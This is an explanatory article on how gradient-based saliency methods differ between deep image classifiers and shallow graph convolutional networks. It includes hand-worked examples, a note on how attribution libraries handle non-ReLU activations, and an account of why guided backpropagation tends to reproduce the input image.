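# How gradient-based saliency methods differ between deep image classifiers and shallow graph networks

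## Image classifiers, graph networks and the gradient

A saliency method scores how much each part of a neural network's input matters to the network's output, and the set of scores is called a saliency map. If the input is a photograph, the parts are pixels, and the map is an image of the same size that is brighter where a pixel matters more. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) mention that people hope such explanations will help engineers debug models and might expose unintended biases.

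The four methods covered here all start from the derivative of the output with respect to the input. The plain gradient is that derivative. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input, while deconvolution and guided backpropagation change one rule in its calculation.

### Layers and the backward pass

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adds a constant called a bias to each result, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum z. The usual function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry in a layer's output is a unit, and a unit is active if its z was positive.

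Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a whole network as one nested expression. With three layers it is

S(x) = W₃ ReLU( W₂ ReLU( W₁x + b₁ ) + b₂ ) + b₃

where x is the input, the W's are the weight matrices and the b's are the biases. The last layer has no ReLU. Its output is one number per class, the class score or logit, and a function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Saliency methods usually explain the score and leave the probability aside. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, give the reason, in connection with a related technique: the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" fell.

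Now for the derivative. The chain rule lets us work back from the output one step at a time. A weight layer contributes its matrix. A ReLU contributes its slope, which is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. Write D for a diagonal matrix with these ones and zeros on its diagonal, one D for each ReLU layer. Then

∂S/∂x = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

In practice, the computer starts with the row of W₃ for the chosen class, multiplies it by D₂, then by W₂, and so on back to the input. This is the backward pass, and the list of numbers it carries from layer to layer is the backward signal. Each D sets the signal to zero at inactive units.

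The weights in this product are the same for every photograph, and only the masks depend on the input, so a change to the image that switches no unit on or off leaves the gradient unchanged. If the network had no non-linear units, the gradient would be the same for every image. Adebayo and colleagues work through this linear case and find that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both return the model's weights, because averaging a constant gradient doesn't change it. The methods can therefore disagree only if the network has non-linear units, and the number of masks between the class score and the input is a rough first measure of how much they can disagree.

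### Convolutional image classifiers

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input, so each unit would need 150,528 weights of its own. A convolutional layer needs far fewer because it uses the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. At each position, it computes a weighted sum of the patch beneath the filter.

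The drawback is that each output depends only on a local patch, though stacking layers widens that patch. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used 3 × 3 filters throughout and pointed out that two such layers in a row cover a 5 × 5 patch of the input and three cover 7 × 7. A convolution is still multiplication by a matrix, with most entries zero and the others repeated, so the product above still holds for the backward pass.

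Max-pooling layers sit between some of the convolutions and shrink the grid by keeping only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block. In the backward pass, the position that held the maximum receives the whole signal, and the other three receive zero. Max-pooling is therefore a second kind of mask that depends on the input. The plain gradient and deconvolution follow the same rule here; Simonyan and colleagues showed that the two methods differ only at the ReLU.

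VGG-16, one of Simonyan and Zisserman's networks, has 16 layers with weights: 13 convolutional layers, with five max-pooling steps among them, followed by three fully connected layers. The last layer gives scores for 1,000 classes. A ReLU follows every weight layer except the last, so the backward signal has to cross 15 ReLU masks in sequence.

Simply adding more layers stopped working at some point. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain network of 34 layers had a higher training error than one of 18. Their remedy was the residual connection, a shortcut that adds the input of a small block of layers to the block's output:

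y = F(x) + x

Here F stands for the layers inside the block. The derivative of y with respect to x is the derivative of F plus the identity matrix, so the gradient has two routes back through the block, one of which bypasses the block's weights. In the original design, each block applies a ReLU after the addition, and that ReLU masks the gradient on both routes. *A Non-Technical Survey on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2018) is therefore nearly right to describe the result as a direct passage to earlier layers, free of interference from later ones.

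ResNet-50 has 50 layers: one convolution at the start, 16 blocks of three convolutions each, and one fully connected layer. A signal that follows every shortcut crosses only 17 ReLU masks (one after the first convolution and one for each block), about as many as in VGG-16. The number of layers and the number of masks on the shortest route can differ widely, which matters when "depth" is used as an explanation.

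The last image classifier we need is Inception v3. Its building block, the inception module, runs convolutions of several sizes in parallel on the same input and joins their outputs. In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) describe a network with ten such modules and 42 layers. They give that layer count for Inception-v2, but *Towards Highly Accurate Coral Texture Images Classification Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the same count for Inception v3.

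### Graph networks

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. In a citation graph the nodes are documents, and an edge joins two documents if one cites the other. Cora, a standard example, has 2,708 documents, 5,429 citation links and seven document classes. Each document has a list of 1,433 entries, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. An entry is 1 if the document contains the word and 0 if it does not.

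The task is node classification. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained their network on the words and links of all the documents but the labels of only 20 per class, then tested it on documents whose labels were not used in training. A document's neighbours provide evidence about it beyond its own words, and a graph network uses that evidence by updating each node from its neighbours' features.

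Kipf and Welling's network is the graph convolutional network, or GCN. One layer of it computes

H = ReLU( Â X W )

X is the table of features, with a row for each node and a column for each word. W is an ordinary matrix of trained weights that all the nodes share. H is the new table, with a row for each node and a column for each hidden unit.

The normalised adjacency matrix, Â, has a row and a column for every node. Before computing it, Kipf and Welling add a self-loop, an edge from each node to itself. The entry for nodes i and j is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) if they are neighbours or the same node, and zero otherwise, where dᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i plus one for the self-loop. For example, if a document has three links and one of its neighbours has eight, the neighbour's features enter the document's update with weight 1/√(4 × 9) = 1/6, and the document's own features enter with weight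 1/√(4 × 4) = 1/4. Multiplying by Â therefore roughly averages features over each node's neighbourhood, using weights that need not add up to 1 and that stay fixed during training.

Two layers make up the standard model:

S = Â ReLU( Â X W₀ ) W₁

The matrix S has a row of class scores for each node. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) uses a small hidden layer of 16 units, a setting taken from Kipf and Welling. Each layer brings in information from one link further away, much as each 3 × 3 convolution widens the patch of pixels that affects an output. With two layers, a document's scores therefore depend on documents up to two links away.

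In the backward pass through this GCN, the signal goes through W₁, Â, a single ReLU mask, W₀ and Â again, whereas in VGG-16 it goes through 15 ReLU masks. Â has no negative entries, so it can spread the signal over neighbouring nodes and shrink it but cannot flip its sign. The two networks also differ in other ways: the GCN has no max-pooling, its input is a table of word indicators, and half of its matrix multiplications use the fixed matrix Â instead of trained weights. Any contrast between their saliency results could therefore have more than one cause.

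*Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the graph attention network, or GAT, which replaces the fixed weights in Â with learned ones. A GAT computes a number for each pair of neighbours from the features of both, then applies a softmax over the neighbourhood. The features therefore affect the scores in two ways, through the sum and through the weights in the sum, and the derivative includes both.

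### From derivatives to one score per part

Simonyan and colleagues motivate the saliency map with a linear model, in which the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. There the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives ∂S/∂x. A large derivative marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot. (Whether this deserves the name "importance" is open to doubt. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, object that sensitivity does not reflect importance accurately, and that there are regions where the prediction hardly responds to the input at all.)

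A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, but a saliency map has only one score per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues use the largest absolute value of the three. If the derivatives are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the pixel's score is 0.7.

Combining derivatives into one score is a bigger problem for graphs, because a node in Cora has 1,433 of them. Each score now measures how much a neighbour contributed to the class score that the network gives a chosen document. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, use the squared norm, which is the sum of the squared derivatives. Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, use the mean of the absolute values. They argue that a norm gives too much influence to a few features with large derivatives, and that a maximum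 works better for three channels than for many features. They did not look for the best choice, which they thought might take an exhaustive analysis. For the three derivatives above, the squared norm is 0.54 and the mean absolute value is 0.33.

Averaging a node's feature scores can hide disagreements between saliency methods. For example, if one method gives a node's two features the values 0.6 and −0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.6, the methods disagree about both features, but the node's mean absolute score is 0.4 either way. When a node has hundreds of features, many such differences can cancel out in the average.

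### Measuring whether two maps agree

Most of the evidence in this field consists of comparisons between two maps, and four measures of similarity recur.

- Spearman rank correlation puts the parts of the input in order of their score in each map and correlates the two orders, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.
- Absolute Spearman correlation does the same after removing the signs, so that a map and its exact negative get 1 where the signed version gives −1.
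- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two pictures patch by patch in brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 when they are identical.
- Cosine similarity treats each map as one long vector and measures the angle between the two, so that 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions, whatever the overall scale.

The choice of similarity measure affects the result. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compares an image classifier's maps before and after randomising its weights, using both absolute rank correlation and Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves. At the classification layer, rank correlation fell more steeply than Pearson correlation, although both were computed on the same maps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that the expected absolute value of SSIM is lowest when one of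 the maps is uncorrelated noise. A low SSIM may therefore reflect either a noisy method or a real change in what the map highlights.

The four methods give clearly different maps on deep image classifiers, but Llorente and colleagues found almost no difference between them on two-layer graph networks. They suggested that the differences accumulate from layer to layer but left the question to future research, and it remains unsettled.

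## The four methods computed by hand on a small network

Three of the four methods differ only in what they do to the backward signal at a ReLU. Let z be the sum that a unit received on the forward pass, and let R be the backward signal that reaches the unit from the layer above. Write 1[z > 0] for a factor that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, set out the rules in one notation. The signal that continues toward the input is

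- 1[z > 0] · R for the plain gradient,
- max(0, R) for deconvolution,
- 1[z > 0] · max(0, R) for guided backpropagation.

SmoothGrad keeps the plain gradient's rule and only adds the averaging.

A unit is either active or inactive, and the signal that reaches it is either positive or negative, so there are four cases to check. With signals of 3 and −3, the rules give:

| Unit | Signal R | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
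|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| active | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| inactive | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the methods by the information they use for masking. The plain gradient uses information from the forward pass, and so from the input image, while deconvolution uses the signal coming down from the higher layers. Guided backpropagation uses both, so it passes on the least.

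### Why their authors proposed them

Deconvolution came first. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to find what pattern in an image excites a given unit in a middle layer. They kept that unit's activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network in reverse. Reversing each layer took three steps. The first undid max-pooling by putting each value back where the maximum had been, using positions recorded on the forward pass (called "switches"). The second applied a ReLU to the reconstructed signal, and the third applied the layer's filters, flipped.

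The second step produces max(0, R). Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that because a ReLU network's feature maps are never negative, a valid reconstruction of one shouldn't be negative either. Their argument is about what a reconstruction should look like and doesn't involve derivatives. They used the pictures to improve an earlier ImageNet classifier. Its first layer had filters for very high and very low frequencies but few for those in between, so they shrank the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 and halved the step between filter positions, and the new network classified better.

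According to Grün and colleagues, Simonyan and colleagues published the plain gradient about a month later. They wanted to find an object in an image using a classifier trained only on image-level labels, and they expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object. They turned their maps into bounding boxes and entered a localisation contest, where the method had an error of 46.4%. The winner, which was trained on object locations, had an error of 29.9%.

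The chain rule for a convolution uses the same flipped filters as deconvolution, so the only difference Simonyan and colleagues found between the two methods was in how they handle the ReLU.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*. They had built an image classifier with no max-pooling, in which some convolutions shrink the grid by moving two positions at a time. Without max-pooling there are no switches, and deconvolution no longer produced recognisable images for the higher layers. They therefore masked the signal wherever either plain backpropagation or deconvolution would. They kept the deconvolution mask because a negative signal belongs to a unit that lowers the activation they wanted to visualise.

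For a fair comparison, Springenberg and colleagues added 2 × 2 max-pooling to the trained network, which restored the switches that deconvolution needs. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while deconvolution failed completely without them. Because adding pooling after training might have put deconvolution at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation again produced cleaner images. They judged both comparisons by eye. They also noted that neither method computes a true gradient, only an "imputed" version of one, which matters when people use the images as importance scores.

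SmoothGrad answers a different complaint, that plain gradient maps look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, conjectured that the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. As an example they moved an image along a short line to a copy that a person couldn't tell apart from the original. The network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal. A local average should then be more informative than the value at one point:

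SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∂S/∂x evaluated at x + εₖ

Each εₖ is a new sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and n is the number of copies. On Inception v3, Smilkov and colleagues preferred the results when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the averaged maps consistently more coherent than the plain ones. They again judged by eye, because nobody has a ground truth for such maps, and they acknowledged that the sharpening might have some other cause.

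Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, explain the noise differently. They trained a classifier on small photographs after covering the same corner of every training image with random pixels. The patch contained no information about the class, but the plain gradient was still non-zero there. They argue that irrelevant features activate units and so pass through the ReLU masks. If so, the natural fix is to change the masks. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) sorts methods for reducing gradient noise into those that add noise, such as SmoothGrad, and those that alter backpropagation.

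### One ReLU layer

The example network has two inputs, x = (2, 1), and four hidden units without biases. The class score is a weighted sum of the hidden units, with output weights (1, 2, −1, 1). In the backward pass, these weights are the signals R that reach the four units.

| Hidden unit | Weights on (x₁, x₂) | z | R | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
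| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the fourth unit is inactive. To finish the backward pass, multiply each unit's surviving signal by its weights and add up the results:

- plain gradient: 1·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) − 1·(1, −1) = (0, 3)
- deconvolution: 1·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) + 1·(−1, 1) = (0, 3)
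- guided backpropagation: 1·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) = (1, 2)

For positive inputs, this network computes 3x₂. Units 3 and 4 together contribute −(x₁ − x₂) whichever of them is active, and adding x₁ + 2x₂ leaves 3x₂. The plain gradient correctly gives 0 for x₁, which has no effect on the output, and 3 for x₂. Guided backpropagation wrongly gives x₁ a score of 1 because it deletes the signal at unit 3 that cancels the effect of x₁ through unit 1.

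Deconvolution gets the right answer by coincidence. Like guided backpropagation, it loses the signal at unit 3, but it also lets through a signal at the inactive unit 4 that contributes the same amount. If unit 4 had an output weight of 2, deconvolution would return (−1, 4), while the plain gradient at this input would still be (0, 3).

The second input still ranks first in all three maps, so anyone who compared only the rankings would conclude that the choice of rule makes no difference here.

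### A second ReLU layer

We now add a layer of two units, a and b, between the four hidden units and the output. Unit a has the old output weights, (1, 2, −1, 1), and unit b has the weights (−1, 3, 0, 0). Both apply a ReLU, and the class score is a − b.

At x = (2, 1), a is 3 and b is 1, so both are active and the score is 2. For positive inputs, a equals 3x₂ and b equals max(0, 3x₂ − x₁), so the score is min(x₁, 3x₂). Here x₁ is smaller than 3x₂, so a small change in x₁ changes the score by the same amount, while a small change in x₂ has no effect.

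The backward pass starts with a signal of 1 at a and −1 at b. For the plain gradient both get through, and the signal at the four hidden units is

1·(1, 2, −1, 1) − 1·(−1, 3, 0, 0) = (2, −1, −1, 1)

The mask removes the last entry, and multiplying by the first-layer weights gives 2·(1, 0) − 1·(0, 1) − 1·(1, −1) = (1, 0). This is correct again, but the ranking of the inputs has flipped, and only the first now matters.

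Guided backpropagation and deconvolution both set the −1 at unit b to zero, so the four hidden units receive (1, 2, −1, 1), the same signal as in the shallower network. The remaining steps are also the same, and guided backpropagation again returns (1, 2) and deconvolution (0, 3). Both maps are unchanged, although the network now computes a different function and the correct ranking is reversed.

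The size of b's output weight doesn't affect them either. If we change it from −1 to −5, the score near this input becomes 5x₁ − 12x₂ and the plain gradient becomes (5, −12), but the other two maps stay the same. Replacing b's own weights with any other numbers wouldn't change those two maps either, because no signal passes back through b.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad (σ = 0.3) | Guided backpropagation | Deconvolution |
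|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU layer | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (0, 3) |
| Two ReLU layers, score a − b | (1, 0) | (0.85, 0.44) | (1, 2) | (0, 3) |
| Two ReLU layers, score a − 5b | (5, −12) | (4.3, −9.8) | (1, 2) | (0, 3) |

In the last row, if we drop the signs, as is usual for images, the plain gradient's scores are 5 and 12, and all the methods rank the second input first. This shared ranking is misleading because raising x₂ lowers the score steeply, yet guided backpropagation and deconvolution both give x₂ a positive value.

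Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, explain that methods that zero out negative signals can fail to highlight inputs that count against the output. They saw signs of this in trained networks of modest depth. One was a digit classifier with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer before its output. They used the maps to choose up to a fifth of the image's pixels to erase in order to turn one digit into another. Guided backpropagation distinguished the two classes poorly, and they suggest this was because it deletes negative signals. In a similar network for DNA sequences, guided backpropagation multiplied by the input gave positive importance to one protein's binding pattern when the score was for a different protein.

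The numbers in the table also depend on applying the modified rules at every ReLU. Arras and colleagues tried modifying all the ReLUs and modifying only those in the convolutional layers, and reported whichever did better. If a and b keep the ordinary rule here and only the first layer gets the modified one, the signal (2, −1, −1, 1) reaches the first layer unchanged. Guided backpropagation then returns (2, 0), which has the right ranking, and deconvolution returns (1, 1). Both maps now also depend on b's output weight. If that weight is −5, they become (6, 0) and (5, 1). Two papers that report results for "guided backpropagation" may therefore have used noticeably different calculations.

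These calculations use hand-picked weights. They show that two rules can be insensitive to part of a network, but not how often this happens in trained networks. Finding that out requires tests on real classifiers, such as Inception v3 with randomised weights.

### What the noise does

SmoothGrad's result on the deeper network comes from a boundary near the input. Where x₁ is less than 3x₂, the score equals x₁ and the gradient is (1, 0). On the other side of the line x₁ = 3x₂, unit b is inactive, the score equals 3x₂, and the gradient is (0, 3). The input (2, 1) lies on the first side. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.3 on each input, about 15% of the noisy copies land on the other side, so the average is

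0.85·(1, 0) + 0.15·(0, 3) ≈ (0.85, 0.44)

(The second number comes from the unrounded share, 14.6%.) The small score for x₂ fairly reflects the fact that the second input takes over nearby, which the plain gradient misses. But the score also depends on σ, which the user chooses. The input values here span a range of 1, so a σ of 0.3 is 30% noise by Smilkov and colleagues' measure, more than they recommend. At 20%, only about 6% of the copies cross the line, and the map is (0.94, 0.17). At 10%, hardly any do, and SmoothGrad returns almost exactly the plain gradient. The score for x₂ also has some sampling error. With 50 copies at σ = 0.3, it would typically vary by about 0.15 from one run to the next.

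On the shallower network, adding noise doesn't change the gradient. In noisy copies where x₂ is larger than x₁, unit 3 switches off and unit 4 switches on, but the gradient is (0, 3) either way. SmoothGrad has an effect only when the noise is large enough to change the masks and those changes alter the gradient.

Smilkov and colleagues note that the same averaging works with any gradient-based method, and they found that it made guided backpropagation's maps more coherent. In the small network, averaging guided backpropagation over the same noise gives about (0.99, 2.01), which doesn't correct the ranking because the signal at b is missing from every noisy copy.

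Noise doesn't change the deconvolution map. The deconvolution rule doesn't use z, so in a network made only of weight layers and ReLUs the map is the same for every input. In the small network, it is (0, 3) at both (2, 1) and (5, 1). In an image classifier, the photograph can affect the map only through the max-pooling switches, which explains why Springenberg and colleagues had trouble with deconvolution after they removed the pooling.

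### When the methods coincide

On a linear model, deconvolution and guided backpropagation return the model's weights, as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do, because their modified rules apply only at ReLUs and the model has none.

The methods agree on a linear model however many layers it has. For a chain of 50 weight matrices with no ReLUs between them, every method gives W₅₀W₄₉…W₁. Inserting a single ReLU layer creates one place where the methods can differ, no matter how many weight matrices the chain has.

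The methods can disagree at a ReLU layer, depending on the signs of the units' inputs and of the signals passed back to them. Guided backpropagation matches the plain gradient exactly if no active unit receives a negative signal. Deconvolution matches guided backpropagation if no inactive unit receives a positive signal. Both conditions can hold even in a network with many ReLU layers, for instance if every weight is positive and every unit is active.

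In the other direction, one ReLU layer can be enough to reverse a ranking. Shrikumar and colleagues use a tiny network that computes the smaller of two inputs as

min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

When x₁ is larger than x₂, the plain gradient is (0, 1) because only the smaller input affects the result. Guided backpropagation removes the negative gradient at the network's only ReLU, which leaves the direct connection from x₁ and gives (1, 0). The two methods therefore assign all the importance to different inputs.

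So the methods agreed on rankings in the first worked example because of its particular weights, and they may not agree in other shallow networks. A second ReLU layer allows differences between the methods to compound. In a network with one ReLU layer, all the methods start from the same signal and differ only in which entries they keep. With two, the methods already have different signals when they reach the lower layer, (2, −1, −1, 1) and (1, 2, −1, 1) in the example, and they then apply different masks to those signals. This is the most direct way differences could build up through depth, but it does not imply that they must build up or that they grow at any particular rate.

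### Networks without ReLUs

Most transformers use a smooth variant of the ReLU. Two common variants are the GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and the SiLU, which multiplies z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A network built from them has no ReLU where the modified rules can be applied, and it is easy to miss how software handles this.

Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, applies its modified rule only to network components of the class torch.nn.ReLU. For guided backpropagation, it takes the ordinary masked signal and sets the negative values to zero. For deconvolution, it sets the negative values to zero in the signal from before the mask. If the network uses GELU or SiLU throughout, Captum finds nothing to modify, and both methods return the plain gradient. The code raises no error, and it prints a message about setting hooks on ReLU activations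 even when it has found no ReLU.

The same thing happens in a network that does use ReLUs but calls them as a function (torch.nn.functional.relu) instead of building them in as modules. Captum's documentation contains a warning about this case and a request to build every ReLU as a module, but no corresponding warning about GELU or SiLU. A network with some ReLUs of each kind would get a mixture of rules, much like the variant above in which only one layer had the modified rule. MindSpore, another framework, similarly requires ReLUs to be objects of its own component class.

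Other libraries also define guided backpropagation for ReLUs only. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* lists it as a rule for ReLU activations. TorchRay implements it as a replacement ReLU whose backward step zeroes the signal if the unit's input or the signal is negative. Xplique's *Guided Backpropagation* describes a filter "at each non-linearity (the ReLUs)" that passes only positive gradients of positive activations.

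The original arguments for the rules don't apply cleanly to smooth activations, so better software alone can't extend them. Zeiler and Fergus rectified the signal because feature maps are never negative, but a GELU's output can be. Kim and colleagues offer a rule that they say holds for any activation function. It passes a signal if the unit's activation times the signal exceeds a threshold. On a ReLU network, a threshold of zero reproduces guided backpropagation, once one multiplies the map by the input and drops the negative scores.

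Three formulations of guided backpropagation that are equivalent on a ReLU can give different results on a GELU. At a GELU with z = −1 and an incoming gradient of −3, the output is about −0.16 and the slope about −0.08, so the plain gradient passes on +0.25. Xplique's wording would block this signal because the activation and the incoming gradient are both negative. Captum's recipe, if someone attached it to GELUs, would let the 0.25 through because it applies the sign check to that value, which is positive. Kim and colleagues' condition would also let the signal through, since the product of two negative numbers is positive.

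If guided backpropagation and deconvolution return exactly the same map as the plain gradient, the first thing to check is whether the software found any ReLUs to modify.

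## Random and trained convolutional networks: when the map reproduces the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, gave a trained VGG-16 a photograph of a tabby cat and made saliency maps for its highest class score and for others they picked at random. The plain gradient produced noisy maps that changed a lot from class to class. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation produced clear pictures that hardly changed. Deconvolution's pictures had an odd texture-like pattern, while guided backpropagation's were cleaner and had lost some of the background.

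A map that looks the same for every class can't explain why the network predicted one class rather than another. Nie and colleagues argue that the two methods largely reproduce the input image. They derive this for a network with random weights, so its maps can't reflect anything learned about the classes.

### How much the maps change with the class

To quantify the observation, Nie and colleagues picked two random classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and computed the L2 distance between the two maps (the square root of the summed squared differences). They used a trained VGG-16 and one with random weights. In both networks, the average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for deconvolution or guided backpropagation. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for deconvolution than for guided backpropagation.

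Noise can also produce a large distance, since two unrelated noise maps of length 1 lie about 1.4 apart. The plain gradient's distance was also large in the random network, which has learned nothing about any class. The measurement is therefore stronger evidence against deconvolution and guided backpropagation than for the plain gradient.

Nie and colleagues also used an adversarial example, an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network misclassify it. They altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The alteration changed both the predicted class and the pattern of active units, so a map that depends on the decision should change too, while a map that reproduces the image should not. The plain gradient's map changed significantly, and the other two stayed almost the same.

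Later attempts at this test gave less clear results. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, attacked VGG-16 in three ways and found that the maps from every existing method they tried looked the same before and after. Kim and colleagues found images where no method's map changed much. They suspect that the attack barely altered the ReLU masks because those images were already close to a decision boundary. All three groups judged the maps by eye, so the 10,000-image measurement deserves more weight than the panda example.

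### Why guided backpropagation recovers the image

The theory starts with a very small network: the input, one convolutional layer with a ReLU, and one fully connected layer that gives the class scores. (Nie and colleagues count the input and call this a three-layer CNN.) The score for one class is

S(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ)

where yⱼ is the jth patch of the image, wᵢ is the ith filter, and Vᵢⱼ is the weight that connects filter i at position j to the class. Every filter weight and every V is an independent sample from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

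In the backward pass, the signal that reaches each hidden unit is simply Vᵢⱼ. Each method then adds up filters to get its map for patch j:

- plain gradient: Σᵢ Vᵢⱼ · 1[wᵢ · yⱼ > 0] · wᵢ
- deconvolution: Σᵢ max(0, Vᵢⱼ) · wᵢ
- guided backpropagation: Σᵢ max(0, Vᵢⱼ) · 1[wᵢ · yⱼ > 0] · wᵢ

The full map consists of these patch maps, put back in their places and added where they overlap.

Random Gaussian filters point in every direction equally often. The ReLU mask removes the half that point away from the patch. Among the filters that remain, the sideways components still cancel on average, but the components along the patch all have the same sign and don't cancel. The average of the masked filters is therefore

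(c/√(2π)) · yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖

which points exactly along the patch. Guided backpropagation multiplies each filter by max(0, Vᵢⱼ), which is never negative and also averages c/√(2π). Since V is independent of the filters, the two averages multiply, and with enough filters the map for each patch approaches a constant times yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖. Adding the overlapping patches gives a constant times the image. This is Theorem 1 of Nie and colleagues, and the class appears nowhere in the result.

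For the plain gradient, the entries of V can be positive or negative and average zero, so the filters that point along the patch cancel each other. For deconvolution, the multipliers are all positive, but the filters average zero because no mask has removed the half that point away from the patch. In both cases only a random remainder is left, which is approximately Gaussian noise by Theorem 2.

A two-pixel patch is enough to show the cancellation. Suppose the patch is y = (1, 1), the layer has eight filters of equal length, and each output weight is 1 or −1, with class B's weights the negatives of class A's.

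| Filter w | w · y | V for class A | V for class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, −2) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| (−2, 1) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| (−2, −1) | −3 | −1 | 1 |

The maps for this patch are:

| Method | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) |
| Deconvolution | (3, −3) | (−3, 3) |
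| Guided backpropagation | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

Only the first four filters are active, and their sum, (4, 4), points in the patch's direction. Guided backpropagation keeps two of the four for class A and the other two for class B. Both of its maps have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the patch, while the maps of the other two methods are perpendicular to the patch and reverse when the class changes. In a layer with hundreds of filters, guided backpropagation would still keep a different subset of the active filters for each class, but the subsets would add up to nearly the same direction.

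Some steps in the proof of Theorem 1 are not rigorous. To get from the patches back to the image, Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have the same length ‖yⱼ‖ and ignore the borders. In a real photograph, a faint patch has a much smaller length than a bold one. Dividing each patch by its own length makes them equally strong, so the map would be the image with its contrast evened out. In the acknowledgements, Nie and colleagues also thank Leon Sixt for pointing out an error in the proof.

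### The same result for other rules and other random weights

The argument relies little on the Gaussian distribution beyond its isotropy, which means that the filters point in every direction equally often. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) prove a version for any isotropic weights with mean zero and for a family of rules they call negative filtering rules. Such a rule deletes some terms of the backward pass, and the remaining signal has a larger inner product with the layer's input than the full gradient does. They conclude that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, any such rule produces a map that is approximately the image.

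This family includes guided backpropagation and a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the units of each layer in proportion to their positive contributions. It excludes deconvolution, which ignores the ReLU masks that the definition assumes.

Read literally, the definition seems too broad, because it also includes a rule that deletes only a single unhelpful term from the gradient. That rule's map would be almost as noisy as the plain gradient. Zheng and colleagues' geometric argument is for rules that delete all the terms that point away from the input, which is the case that matters for guided backpropagation.

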